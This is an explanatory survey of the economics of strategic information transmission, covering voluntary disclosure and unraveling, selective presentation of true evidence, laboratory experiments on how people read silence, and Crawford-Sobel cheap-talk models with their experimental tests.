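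In a simple example of the argument, with invented numbers, a third of banks are strong, a third middling and a third bad, with assets worth 1, 0.7 and 0. Investors renew their loans to a bank only if they expect its assets to be worth at least 0.6. The average is 0.57, so without further information they withdraw. Keeping the loans is worth 1 to a bank, and proving the value of its assets costs 0.1. If there is no stress test, strong and middling banks prove their value, and investors correctly conclude that the silent banks are bad.

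Now suppose the regulator will publish a grade after the banks have decided whether to speak. Strong banks get an A 95 per cent of the time and otherwise a B. Middling banks get a B 95 per cent of the time and otherwise a C. Bad banks get a B 2 per cent of the time and otherwise a C. Only strong banks can get an A, so a strong bank that says nothing keeps its loans at least 95 per cent of the time. That is better than paying 0.1 to keep them for certain, so strong banks stay silent.

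Because strong banks stay silent, a silent bank with a B would more likely be strong than bad, by odds of five to two, even if every middling bank still disclosed. Investors would therefore renew its loans. Middling banks can then rely on getting a B, so they stop disclosing too, and in the end no bank discloses anything. Investors also know less than they did without the test, so they now withdraw from 5 per cent of middling banks and lend to 2 per cent of bad ones.

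Quigley and Walther call this process reverse unraveling. A slight improvement in the outside test may cause a large fall in voluntary disclosure. If strong banks in the example got an A only 85 per cent of the time, there would again be an equilibrium in which all but the bad banks disclosed. In a financial panic, a regulator may want strong banks to stay quiet because their silence protects weaker banks from a run.

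The argument requires banks to decide whether to disclose before they see the test result, because a strong bank that could wait would prove its value after an unlucky grade. Quigley and Walther defend this assumption by arguing that investors react to a failed test very quickly, while audited evidence takes much longer to prepare. The argument also requires that the sender gain little from looking excellent rather than good. Lenders mostly care whether they will be repaid, whereas shareholders benefit from every increase in value, so the model predicts that the best firms are more likely to disclose if they are financed by shares than by debt.

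Outside information does not always discourage disclosure. In Quigley and Walther's model, slightly better outside information tends to increase disclosure when receivers are initially optimistic. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that public information can lead managers to reveal more. In Dye's model of damages, public information that arrives before the seller learns anything does not change how often he discloses. Quigley and Walther also cite research on the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which found that the tested banks wrote off fewer loans and reclassified their loan losses more often. They read this as a loss of transparency, which fits their theory, although the banks might also have changed their accounts simply to look better in the tests.

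## True but selected evidence, and how people read it

A seller who can prove his item's quality has one fact to reveal or hide, but many senders have more evidence than they can show. A newspaper can print only some of the day's stories, and a job applicant may be allowed only two letters of recommendation. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds. Readers of these advertisements may think too highly of the company even if every figure is correct.

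Suppose a sender has N true items and can show at most K of them. Concealment means leaving some of the K places empty, so a sceptical receiver can see that something is missing. Selection means filling all K places with the most favourable of the N items. The receiver then sees no gap, and what she should infer depends on how many items the sender had to choose from.

### One pass from how many tests?

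Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good product passes each test with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The seller runs one test, the product passes, and the seller shows the buyer the result. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the product is good rises from 0.5 to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67.

Now suppose he runs three tests but can show only one result, and the buyer knows this. He shows a pass if he has one, so a pass tells her only that the product passed at least one test out of three. A good product does this unless it fails all three, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. For a bad product the probability is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. Therefore

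P(good | one pass shown) = 0.936 ÷ (0.936 + 0.657) = 0.59

If he runs ten tests, 97 per cent of bad products have a pass to show, and the probability is only 0.51.

| Tests run | Bad products with a pass to show | P(good) after a pass | P(good) after no pass | Correlation between quality and the buyer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
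| 10 | 97% | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.12 |

If a product has one pass and two fails, a buyer who saw all three results would put the probability at 0.40, lower than before the tests. A seller who can choose which results to show can withhold the fails.

The last column uses Farina and colleagues' measure of how informative communication is, a correlation that is 0 when the buyer learns nothing and 1 when she learns everything. In this example, she learns slightly more from the best of three tests than from a single test. When the seller runs more tests, a pass is weaker evidence of a good product because a bad one has more chances to pass, but having no pass at all is stronger evidence of a bad product. With ten tests, only about one seller in 70 has no pass, so the buyer rarely benefits from that stronger evidence.

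### Showing the best K of N

Milgrom's 1981 paper on the salesman also covers a seller who has N results but can show only K of them. In the equilibrium Milgrom describes, the seller shows his K best results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The unraveling argument still applies to the K results he can show. If he could show three results but shows only two passes, the buyer assumes the third is a fail, so the seller gains nothing by withholding it. The other N − K results remain undisclosed because the seller has no room for them.

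Letting the seller show more results therefore helps the buyer. If the seller in the example runs ten tests and can show three results, three passes raise the probability of a good product to 0.62, and the correlation is 0.47 instead of 0.12. Farina and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of tests (N), this equilibrium becomes more informative as the number of results the seller can show (K) increases.

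If K stays fixed while N grows, the information eventually disappears. The chance that a bad product has at least one pass is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, which approaches 1, and so does the chance that it has at least K passes. Almost every seller then sends the same message, and the buyer's belief returns to her prior. In 1990, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty gave conditions under which this happens when a seller can show one pass-or-fail result. Farina and colleagues extended the result to any K and to tests with more than two grades. The extended result requires a finite set of grades and some chance that a bad product earns the top one. When results can take any value on a continuous scale, Alfredo Di Tillio and colleagues showed that selection from a larger pool can be more informative, depending on how often extreme results occur.

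Other equilibria exist. A buyer must believe a seller who can prove that his quality is 0.9, but a bad product can also pass a test. The buyer could therefore treat any result as a bad sign, and sellers would then show nothing. Farina and colleagues rule this out by assuming that she responds more favourably to better evidence, and participants in their experiment did so in 90 per cent of comparisons. They also assume that the buyer knows N, which real buyers often do not, but they show that the main predictions still hold in a simple case with K = 1 where only the seller knows N.

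### What senders chose to show

Farina and colleagues tested the theory on 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The urns held balls marked A, B, C or D. The red urn had 45 per cent As and 10 per cent Ds, and the yellow urn had the reverse. The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls from it, then showed the receiver up to K of them. The receiver guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when this guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

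K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50. Each student played 30 rounds with one combination of K and N, and after each round both players saw everything that had happened. The table covers the last 15 rounds. The "available" column shows the correlation an ideal receiver would have achieved, given what senders actually did, and the "achieved" column shows the correlation real receivers achieved.

| K | N | Places that senders filled | Predicted correlation | Available | Achieved |
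|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When senders had no choice of balls, they left about a third of the places empty. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled nearly all the places and mostly picked good balls. Across all six treatments, 56 per cent of senders followed the fully selective strategy in at least four out of five rounds.

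The results for K = 3 followed the predicted rise and fall. Ten balls from the red urn include at least three As 90 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the yellow urn, so three As are strong evidence of a red urn. With 50 balls, even the yellow urn yields at least three As 89 per cent of the time, so three As are very weak evidence. For K = 1, the decline was much smaller than predicted, and the fall in receivers' performance was not statistically significant.

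Senders with 50 balls gave away more information than the theory predicts because some of them did not take full advantage of selection. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group senders by how far their messages fell short of the most favourable ones available. With K = 3 and N = 50, 71 per cent were selective, much as the theory predicts, but 17 per cent were what the researchers call deception averse. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow, even though they nearly always had As to show. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the selective senders.

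Senders in this game seem to have been unwilling to mislead people with true evidence. A dislike of lying does not explain their behaviour, because none of them could lie. Experiments on cheap talk also find senders who reveal more than they would if they cared only about money. Most earlier disclosure experiments could not detect this excess, because the theory predicted full disclosure and senders could not reveal more than that.

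### How receivers read selected evidence

Receivers understood that senders were selecting evidence but did not allow for it enough. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, the correct probability of a red urn was 82 per cent, and receivers guessed 82 on average. When the sender had 50 balls and could show one, the correct probability after an A from a fully selective sender was almost exactly 50 per cent, but receivers guessed 64. A little of this optimism was justified, because the deception-averse senders sometimes held back their As when the urn was yellow. Even allowing for what senders actually did, guesses in that treatment were 10 percentage points too high on average.

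For messages of similar quality with K = 3, receivers' guesses were 28 points lower when N was 50 than when it was 3, but they should have been 43 points lower. Guesses were too high on average in all six treatments, by 5 to 12 points.

Receivers in the experiment overestimated by about the same amount whether the sender hid a bad ball or picked a good one. When K and N were both 1, they overestimated by 10 points after seeing no ball and by 5 after seeing one. When K was 1 and the sender had more than one ball to choose from, they overestimated by 10 to 12 points after seeing the chosen ball. Selection caused more error overall, because senders with many balls selected nearly every time, while those with a single ball concealed it only a third of the time.

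### Rules against concealment and selection

A rule that made senders fill all K places would have little effect when N is large, because they already fill them. When K = N it would stop concealment, but Farina and colleagues found that this could make messages less informative. A deception-averse sender who sees a yellow urn may hide an A, and the empty place then correctly suggests a yellow urn, but the rule would make him show the A. For an ideal receiver, the rule would lower the correlation from 0.46 to 0.44 when K and N are both 1, and from 0.73 to 0.69 when both are 3.

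Real receivers might still benefit if they find it easier to interpret a ball that the sender had to show. The researchers simulated this for K = N = 1. Without a mandate, the simulated correlation was 0.32, close to the 0.31 in the experiment. With a mandate, it stayed at 0.32 if receivers responded to each message as before, and rose to 0.34 if their average response to each message became correct. The estimate depends on the share of deception-averse senders, which was 18 per cent in this treatment. A market with fewer such sellers would gain more from a mandate.

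Selection is harder to prohibit, because an outsider can only detect it by auditing how the sender chose the evidence or by finding a pattern in many disclosures. An employer could instead ask every applicant for the same details of their work experience, which reduces N. But this can backfire, since the students learned slightly more from seeing the best three of ten balls than from seeing every ball when there were only three. Asking for two letters of recommendation instead of one raises K, which helps in the model, although a busy reader may not have time for both. A sender could also condense all the evidence into a few figures, as American nutrition labels do, but someone has to verify the summary, and it leaves some information out.

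### How people read silence

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, a computer gave the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. He could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and he had no other evidence to choose from. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender always wanted a high one. According to the unraveling argument, senders will report every number above 1 and receivers will guess 1 after silence.

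The main sessions involved 324 people, mostly undergraduates, who each played 45 rounds at Harvard Business School. Senders reported over 90 per cent of 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of 3s, but only 45 per cent of 2s and 11 per cent of 1s. Without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.3 when the sender reported nothing, though the true average was about 1.8. Senders who hid a 2 had therefore judged receivers correctly and did better than if they had reported it.

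Receivers would also have been wrong to guess 1 every time, because senders hid so many 2s, and even some 3s, that the average hidden number was above 1. Always guessing 1 is only correct if senders expect it. Receivers needed to know how often senders actually hid each number, and they misjudged this. In the sessions where players kept the same role throughout, receivers thought that senders had reported 27 per cent of 2s, when the real figure was 42 per cent. They therefore overestimated the chance that silence meant a 2 and underestimated the chance that it meant a 1.

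Jin and colleagues tried several ways to correct the mistake. Switching roles between rounds had little effect, and many people who hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers. In a separate task with ten times the usual stakes, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some participants how often senders in their session had reported each number, but this did not lower their guesses when a sender stayed silent.

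Telling players the secret number after every round did work. In those sessions, the average guess after silence fell from 2.2 in the first 15 rounds to 1.5 in the last 15, almost exactly the true average of the hidden numbers by then. Senders responded by reporting more 2s, although they still hid a third of them in the last five rounds. Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure works best when buyers soon discover what a seller left out, as they do with the crunchiness of a cereal they buy every week. Diners, however, may never learn how clean a restaurant's kitchen is.

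A report with one obvious omission, as when Grossman's doctor leaves out the lawsuits, might be easier to interpret than complete silence. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this idea on 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played a version of Jin and colleagues' game without feedback. The other half played a version in which the sender had two independent numbers and could report both, one or neither.

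Senders with two numbers were more open about bad news, reporting 33 per cent of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17 per cent for senders with one number. They reported exactly one number in 37 per cent of rounds, and when the two numbers differed, they almost always hid the lower one. They expected receivers to infer that a hidden number was low, predicting an average guess of 1.75 when the other number was visible and 1.97 when both were hidden.

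Receivers did not see through the selective reporting. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.58, compared with 2.25 in the game with one number, and the true averages were below 2 in both. They were no more suspicious when the sender had reported the other number. Many thought the hidden number might well be higher than the reported one, as if the sender had left it out by chance. Senders overestimated how skeptical receivers would be, and so revealed more bad news than was in their own interest.

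### Naivety and the sender's incentives

Farina and colleagues suggest that one kind of naivety explains why people misread both silence and selected evidence. In their extended model, some receivers treat a selected item as if the sender had picked it at random and draw no conclusion from a missing one. The others reason as the theory assumes. A fixed mixture of the two types produces errors that vary across treatments roughly as the researchers observed.

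Naivety probably explains only part of this. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment guessed between 1.25 and 1.5 on average even when the sender had reported that the number was 1. Some may have guessed high out of sympathy for an honest sender, and careless guesses about the lowest number can only be too high. But neither sympathy nor carelessness explains why receivers misjudged how often senders reported each number, or why they improved with feedback.

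Naive buyers give a seller a reason to collect evidence that he does not intend to show. In the example with tests, suppose the seller does not yet know whether his product is good. A naive buyer puts the probability of a good product at 0.67 if she sees a pass and 0.5 if she sees nothing. If he runs one test and hides a fail, her average belief is 0.45 × 0.67 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.58. If he runs ten, he almost always has at least one pass to show, so the average rises to 0.66. He gains nothing by running more tests if the buyer is sophisticated and knows how many he ran. The average of her possible posteriors equals her prior, so her average belief is 0.5 in both cases.

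The extra tests also make the naive buyer worse at telling products apart. With one test, the probability she assigns to a product being good averages 0.60 for good products and 0.55 for bad ones. With ten, the averages are 0.67 and 0.66. If one buyer in five is naive and the others are sophisticated, running ten tests instead of one still raises the average belief by about 0.02, which is worthwhile for the seller if the extra tests are cheap enough.

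If buyers cannot see how many tests the seller ran, he has a reason to run extra ones in secret, even if all the buyers are sophisticated. They will expect this and discount his results, so he may end up paying for tests that gain him nothing. Farina and colleagues fixed N in advance, so their experiment does not show how many tests people would run if they could choose.

### Evidence from markets

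According to Farina and colleagues, two field studies also found excessive concealment: Alan Mathios's 2000 study of nutrition labels on salad dressings and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie's 2003 study of restaurant hygiene cards. Jin and colleagues mention that lower-ranked business schools are less likely to display their rankings on their websites. Naive customers are only one possible explanation for the concealment in all these markets.

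Research on films provides more direct evidence of naivety. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied films that distributors did not show to critics before release. These films tended to be worse than others, but the data suggest that audiences did not fully allow for this.

The best natural test of unraveling may be the American streetcar industry of the 1890s, which Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020) studied in *Learning to Disclose*. Streetcar companies needed a lot of capital to electrify their lines, and much of it came from distant investors. Most of the companies had no legal duty to publish their earnings. In 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, the main financial newspaper of the time, began a quarterly supplement with information on almost every streetcar company.

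Several assumptions of the unraveling argument were close to true in this market. Investors could be confident that a company knew its own earnings. The newspaper paid the direct cost of publication, and local rivals could already judge a line's profits by counting passengers. Investors also appear to have believed the figures, since differences in earnings relative to capital accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in share prices.

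About a quarter of the companies in the sample withheld their earnings from the first supplement, but by the seventh only 5 per cent had never disclosed them. The average profitability of the companies that were still silent fell over time, as the more profitable ones began to report. The unraveling argument predicts this order, but the process took more than a year instead of happening at once. Part of the rise in disclosure came from the way it was measured, because the researchers counted a company as disclosing from its first report onwards.

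Bourveau and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which managers differ in how many steps ahead they think. A manager who expects other companies to disclose at random reports only if his company is better than average. Each further step of thinking takes him through another round of the unraveling argument and lowers the value above which he reports. The researchers estimate that many managers thought only a few steps ahead at first and further ahead later. Their model fits the data better than one in which everyone reasons perfectly from the start, even after they allow for a common disclosure cost and changes in competition and fundraising.

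In the model, companies make the mistakes, whereas in Jin and colleagues' laboratory the senders judged their audience well and the receivers were naive. Bourveau and colleagues assumed that experience with railway companies had already taught investors how to interpret silence. If investors were instead too generous to silent companies at first and gradually became more sceptical, disclosure could have spread in much the same way. The newspaper blamed the companies. In 1894 it called their reluctance to publish earnings "short sighted" and predicted that most would eventually learn the value of investors' confidence.

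## Cheap talk: how much unverifiable claims can convey

Most advice is cheap talk, meaning claims that the listener cannot check. It can still inform a buyer if the speaker wants nearly the same outcome as she does. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much it can tell her.

The seller in the running example always wants the highest price he can get. For now, a dealer who hopes the buyer will come back takes his place. He would like her to pay a little more than the item is worth, but not so much that she feels cheated. The quality q is still equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the buyer's payoff is still −(a − q)², where a is the price she names. The dealer's payoff is −(a − q − b)², where b is his bias, so his ideal price is q + b.

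### Why honesty breaks down

Suppose b = 0.12 and the buyer believes any number the dealer states. If the quality is 0.5, he says 0.62 and gets the price he wants. A buyer who understands this subtracts 0.12 from every claim. But then the dealer does better by adding 0.24, so she should subtract 0.24, and so on. More generally, if she could work out the exact quality from his words, he would describe each item the way he would describe one whose quality is 0.12 higher. Full revelation is therefore not an equilibrium, however small the bias.

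Vaguer language can survive. Suppose the dealer says "low" when the quality is below some cut-off c and "high" when it is above. The buyer pays the average quality in each group, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". A dealer whose item is exactly at the cut-off must like the two prices equally, because otherwise dealers just to one side of it would switch words. His ideal price, c + b, therefore has to lie halfway between them:

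c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.12, the cut-off is 0.26 and the prices are 0.13 and 0.63. A dealer with quality 0.2 would ideally get a price of 0.32. He would like to exaggerate slightly, but the only way to do so is to say "high", which brings a price of 0.63, and that is further from his ideal than 0.13.

The same reasoning works for any number of intervals. If a boundary t separates an interval of length L from a higher one of length M, the two prices are t − L/2 and t + M/2. Their midpoint is t + (M − L)/4, which must equal t + b, and so

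M = L + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.04, the difference is 0.16, and four intervals fit between 0 and 1, with lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. Five intervals would not fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.6. In general, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use this limit as a benchmark for language models that play the sender.

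| Bias | Most intervals possible | Cut-offs | Prices | Buyer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.035 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.013 |
| 0 | no limit | | q | 0 |

Because the dealer is tempted to exaggerate, his favourable claims have to be vaguer than his unfavourable ones. With a bias of 0.04, the most favourable claim he can credibly make is that the quality is in roughly the top half. Once the bias reaches 0.25, he cannot credibly distinguish even two intervals of quality, so nothing he says affects the price.

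The dealer suffers from this too. His average loss equals the buyer's average squared error plus b², so before he learns the quality, he wants her to be as well informed as possible. With b = 0.12, he loses 0.050 on average in the two-interval equilibrium, but would lose only 0.014 if he could commit to telling the truth.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a wide range of preferences and distributions, not only for the uniform distribution used here. Some statements in their existence proof were incorrect. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected them, and the theorem still holds.

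### Babbling and other equilibria

An equilibrium in which the buyer learns nothing, called the babbling equilibrium, exists at every level of bias. If she ignores whatever the dealer says, he loses nothing by choosing his words at random, and if he chooses them at random, she is right to ignore them. This holds even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. The philosopher David Lewis used the example of the sexton who signalled to Paul Revere with lanterns, one if the British troops were coming by land and two if by sea. If Revere had ignored the lanterns, it would not have mattered how many the sexton lit.

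When a seller has proof, a buyer cannot reasonably plan to ignore it, so Milgrom could dismiss equilibria in which the buyer does so as unnatural. That argument does not apply to cheap talk. With b = 0.04, there are equilibria with one, two, three and four intervals, and the usual restrictions on beliefs after unexpected messages rule out none of them. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of cheap-talk theory and experiments, explain that this is because each outcome can arise with every message in use, so no message is unexpected.

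Economists have proposed other ways to choose among equilibria. Joseph Farrell's test rejects an equilibrium if some group of senders could make a new statement about themselves that only they would want the receiver to believe. This is too strict for Crawford and Sobel's model, where it rejects every equilibrium whenever an informative one exists. Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel instead reject an equilibrium if the lowest type of sender would rather reveal himself. With b = 0.12, a dealer whose item is worthless would like a price of 0.12. Babbling gives him 0.5, so he would rather admit the truth and get 0. The two-interval equilibrium gives him 0.13, which is so close to the price he wants that he would rather not reveal himself. Their test therefore picks the more informative equilibrium, as Crawford and Sobel did.

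Equilibrium determines what a message implies but not how it is worded. For example, every dealer in the top interval might announce that his item has a quality of 1. Almost all of them would be lying, but a buyer who knows that they all say this would pay 0.63, the average quality of their items.

An unreliable channel can convey more than a reliable one. Blume and colleagues describe a game, based on an idea of Roger Myerson's, with two equally likely types of sender. The first type wants the receiver to identify him. The second wants her to stay unsure, but would rather pass for the first type than be found out. If the channel is reliable, no information gets through, because silence would reveal the second type. Suppose instead that the message goes by a pigeon that gets lost half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver puts the chance of the second type at only 2/3, which leaves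 her willing to play safe. The second type is therefore willing to send no pigeon, so one that arrives is good evidence of the first type. Survey researchers use a similar method when they ask employees about theft. They tell each employee to roll a die in private and, if it shows a six, to answer "yes" whatever the truth.

### Sellers who always want a higher price

The original seller wants the highest price he can get, whatever the quality. If one statement led to a price of 0.6 and another to 0.4, he would always make the first. All the statements he uses must therefore lead to the same price, and since the buyer is right on average, that price is 0.5. The dealer's claims were credible because, unlike this seller, a dealer with a poor item did not want too high a price.

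A seller can credibly say more if he has several things to sell. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, showed that an expert can make credible comparisons even when everyone knows his motives. Suppose he has two items with independent qualities, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and wants to maximize their total price. If he says which one is better, the buyer expects a quality of 2/3 for that item and 1/3 for the other. The total is 1 whichever he names, so he has no reason to lie. The buyer's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.056 per item. If he ranks ten items, it falls to 0.015.

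He can still convey information if he earns twice as much commission on item 1, as long as the buyer knows this. If he were asked only which item is better, he would always say item 1. But he could tell her whether the quality of item 2 is above or below 0.18 + 0.65 × the quality of item 1. If it is above, she pays about 0.39 for item 1 and 0.72 for item 2. If it is below, she pays about 0.61 and 0.28. His commission is the same in both cases, so he has no reason to lie.

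A suitable comparison of this kind always exists. The two qualities can be represented as a point in a square, with a line through the centre dividing the square into two regions, one for each possible statement. If one statement pays the seller more, gradually rotating the line through half a circle swaps the two statements and so reverses the advantage. At some angle in between, both statements must pay the seller equally.

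Whether the seller benefits from such comparisons depends on how the buyer uses them. If she will buy only the better item, he gets 2/3 instead of 1/2. If she values the pair by its weaker member, as with two links in a chain, he gets 1/3, less than if he had said nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's general result is that talk always helps the expert if his preferences are quasiconvex, which roughly means that he prefers extremes to averages, and hurts him if they are quasiconcave.

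Even with a single unknown fact, talk can work if the sender's payoff does not rise steadily with the receiver's belief. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that such a sender gains credibility by making the information that serves him best less precise. In an invented example, an adviser earns a commission of 1 if his client buys fund A, 2 if she buys fund B, and nothing if she buys neither. Only one fund suits her, and each is equally likely to be the one. She will buy a fund only if she is at least 75 per cent sure it is the right one. If she trusted the adviser completely, he would always recommend B, so she cannot trust him completely.

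Suppose instead that he recommends B whenever it suits her and also in a third of the cases where A does. When he recommends A, she knows it suits her and buys it. When he recommends B, she is exactly 75 per cent sure that it suits her, which leaves her indifferent between buying it and buying nothing. If she buys B half the time he recommends it, either recommendation earns him 1 on average, so he has no reason to change his approach. Without any advice, she would have bought nothing.

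Lipnowski and Ravid's general result can be shown on a graph of the adviser's commission against the client's probability that B is right for her. The commission is 1 at low probabilities, 0 in the middle and 2 at high probabilities. The most he can earn through cheap talk is 1, the height of the dip once it is filled to the level of its lower side. (The filled-in graph is called the quasiconcave envelope.) An adviser who could commit in advance to the same habit would average about 1.67, because his client could then follow every recommendation.

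All these schemes require the listener to know what the speaker wants. A buyer who wrongly thought the commissions were equal would trust a biased ranking.

### Asking a second expert

A buyer who distrusts one expert might consult two. In a 2001 study of how legislatures use committees, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan gave conditions under which two biased experts reveal everything they know. If both experts want high prices, for example, the buyer can pay the lower of the two figures they report. An expert who expects the other to be honest then gains nothing by exaggerating. The experts could still cheat her by agreeing on an inflated figure beforehand.

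Experts with opposite biases are harder to deal with. Suppose one wants a price 0.1 above the quality and the other wants it 0.1 below. The first reports 0.52 and the second 0.50. If the quality is 0.50, the first has exaggerated and gains from any price between 0.50 and 0.70. If it is 0.52, the second has understated it and gains from any price between 0.32 and 0.52. To deter both lies, the buyer must pay at most 0.32 or at least 0.70, even though both experts report a quality of about 0.5.

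Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that full revelation about a single quantity depends on implausible beliefs like these. If experts sometimes make small mistakes, they will disagree slightly without anyone lying, and a sensible buyer would settle on a price near 0.51. But an expert who expects this can move the price by slightly distorting his report.

Battaglini's solution applies when there are at least two quantities to learn. Suppose a minister must set budgets for roads and schools. One adviser wants to overspend on roads but has no bias about schools, and the other has the opposite preferences. She should ask the roads enthusiast about schools and the schools enthusiast about roads. Each then influences only the budget on which he agrees with her, so the size of his bias does not matter, and the two reports cannot contradict each other. If an adviser wants both budgets to be too high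 by the same amount, she can ask him about the difference between them. The method works for almost any pair of biases, as long as they do not point along the same line.

In the laboratory, consulting two senders works when the right question to ask each is obvious. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a version with two quantities that could each take two values. Receivers identified the true state more often with two senders than with one. Senders revealed far more when they could speak only about the quantity on which they and the receiver agreed. They revealed less when the researchers removed one of the four states, so that two reports could together imply an impossible state, leaving the receiver to guess who had lied. In a similar experiment, Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson found that revelation disappeared when senders had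 to report a combination of the two quantities, as with the difference between the budgets. Senders instead exaggerated in the direction of their bias.

Receivers also have to know what the senders' biases are. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) kept the biases secret and had two senders report on a single number. The senders exaggerated, and the receivers coped fairly well at first by averaging the two reports. But the exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down.

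### What people do with cheap talk

The best-known experiment with one sender is in Cai and Wang's 2003 working paper, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, which they published in revised form in 2006. A computer showed the sender the number 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender told the receiver one of these numbers, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action matched the true number, and senders earned most when it was higher by an amount d, which both players knew. The players, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, never had the same partner twice.

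The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the main sessions.

| Bias (d) | True number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual | True number and action: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
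| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.21 |

In the experiment, communication got worse as the sender's bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and receivers relied more on what they were told. Economists call this overcommunication, and later experiments have found it repeatedly.

At d = 4, where only babbling is an equilibrium, senders said "9" in 332 of 580 cases. The true number in those cases averaged 6.0, and receivers' choices averaged 6.6. When senders said "5", the true number averaged 3.3 and receivers' choices averaged 4.3. The messages did contain information, but receivers took them too literally to profit from it. They earned an average of 66 points a round, and would have earned about 72 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Receivers also trust senders too much in disclosure experiments, but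 there it lets senders reveal less than the theory predicts.

One explanation is that people dislike lying. Uri Gneezy found in 2005 that people turned down a profitable choice more often when it required a lie than when it had the same consequences without one. In a model by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, senders dislike bigger lies more and quality has no upper limit. Every sender exaggerates, but those with better items still make higher claims, so an experienced listener can work out the truth. Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer filmed senders' eyes and found that their pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies. Guilt or the mental effort of deceiving someone might explain this.

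Cai and Wang preferred a different explanation, in which people think only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A slightly cleverer sender expects to be believed, so he names the action he wants. A sender who expects receivers to correct for this says "9" every time. In a session where 32 students played 31 rounds with d = 4, two behaved like the first type of sender, eight like the second and ten like the third. Four others responded well to how receivers actually behaved, and eight fitted no pattern.

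This explains an odd pattern in the data that honesty does not. A sender who adds 4 to the truth says "5" when the number is 1, and in 44 per cent of the cases where senders said "5", the number was 1. Such lies still convey a lot of information because they are predictable.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested the two explanations against each other with 240 students in Hong Kong. In one of their games, the sender sees a colour, blue or green, and can say "blue", "green" or "either". He earns most if the colour is blue and the receiver believes it is. If it is green, he does best when she stays unsure and takes a safe option. A sender who expects her to take him at his word will say "blue" when it is blue and "either" when it is green. Both statements are true, and using them this way reveals the colour, even though he chose them only to earn more.

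Most of the students played in teams of two and wrote to their teammates about what to do and why, which let the researchers see what they expected from their opponents. In the vast majority of cases, senders who told the truth were also doing what was best for them given those expectations. Their honesty in a separate task, where they reported dice rolls for money with no receiver, did little to predict their honesty in the games. Knowing that a round would count towards their opponents' pay did not change how honest they were, which suggests that kindness was not their motive.

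The evidence favours limited reasoning as the main cause of people revealing too much, though probably not the only one. Daniel Wood estimated the influence of limited reasoning and honesty in his own experiment and found that honesty played a smaller part. If people reveal too much because the game is hard to think through, they should play closer to equilibrium in an easier game. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese participants, found that they did when the number of states fell from five to three.

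Practice has had less consistent effects. Cai and Wang saw no clear change over 31 rounds. Andreas Blume and colleagues ran an experiment for 60 rounds and showed players what the whole group of senders had done. In that experiment, senders learned to reveal less and receivers became less gullible.

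## Bayesian persuasion: choosing the test before the result is known

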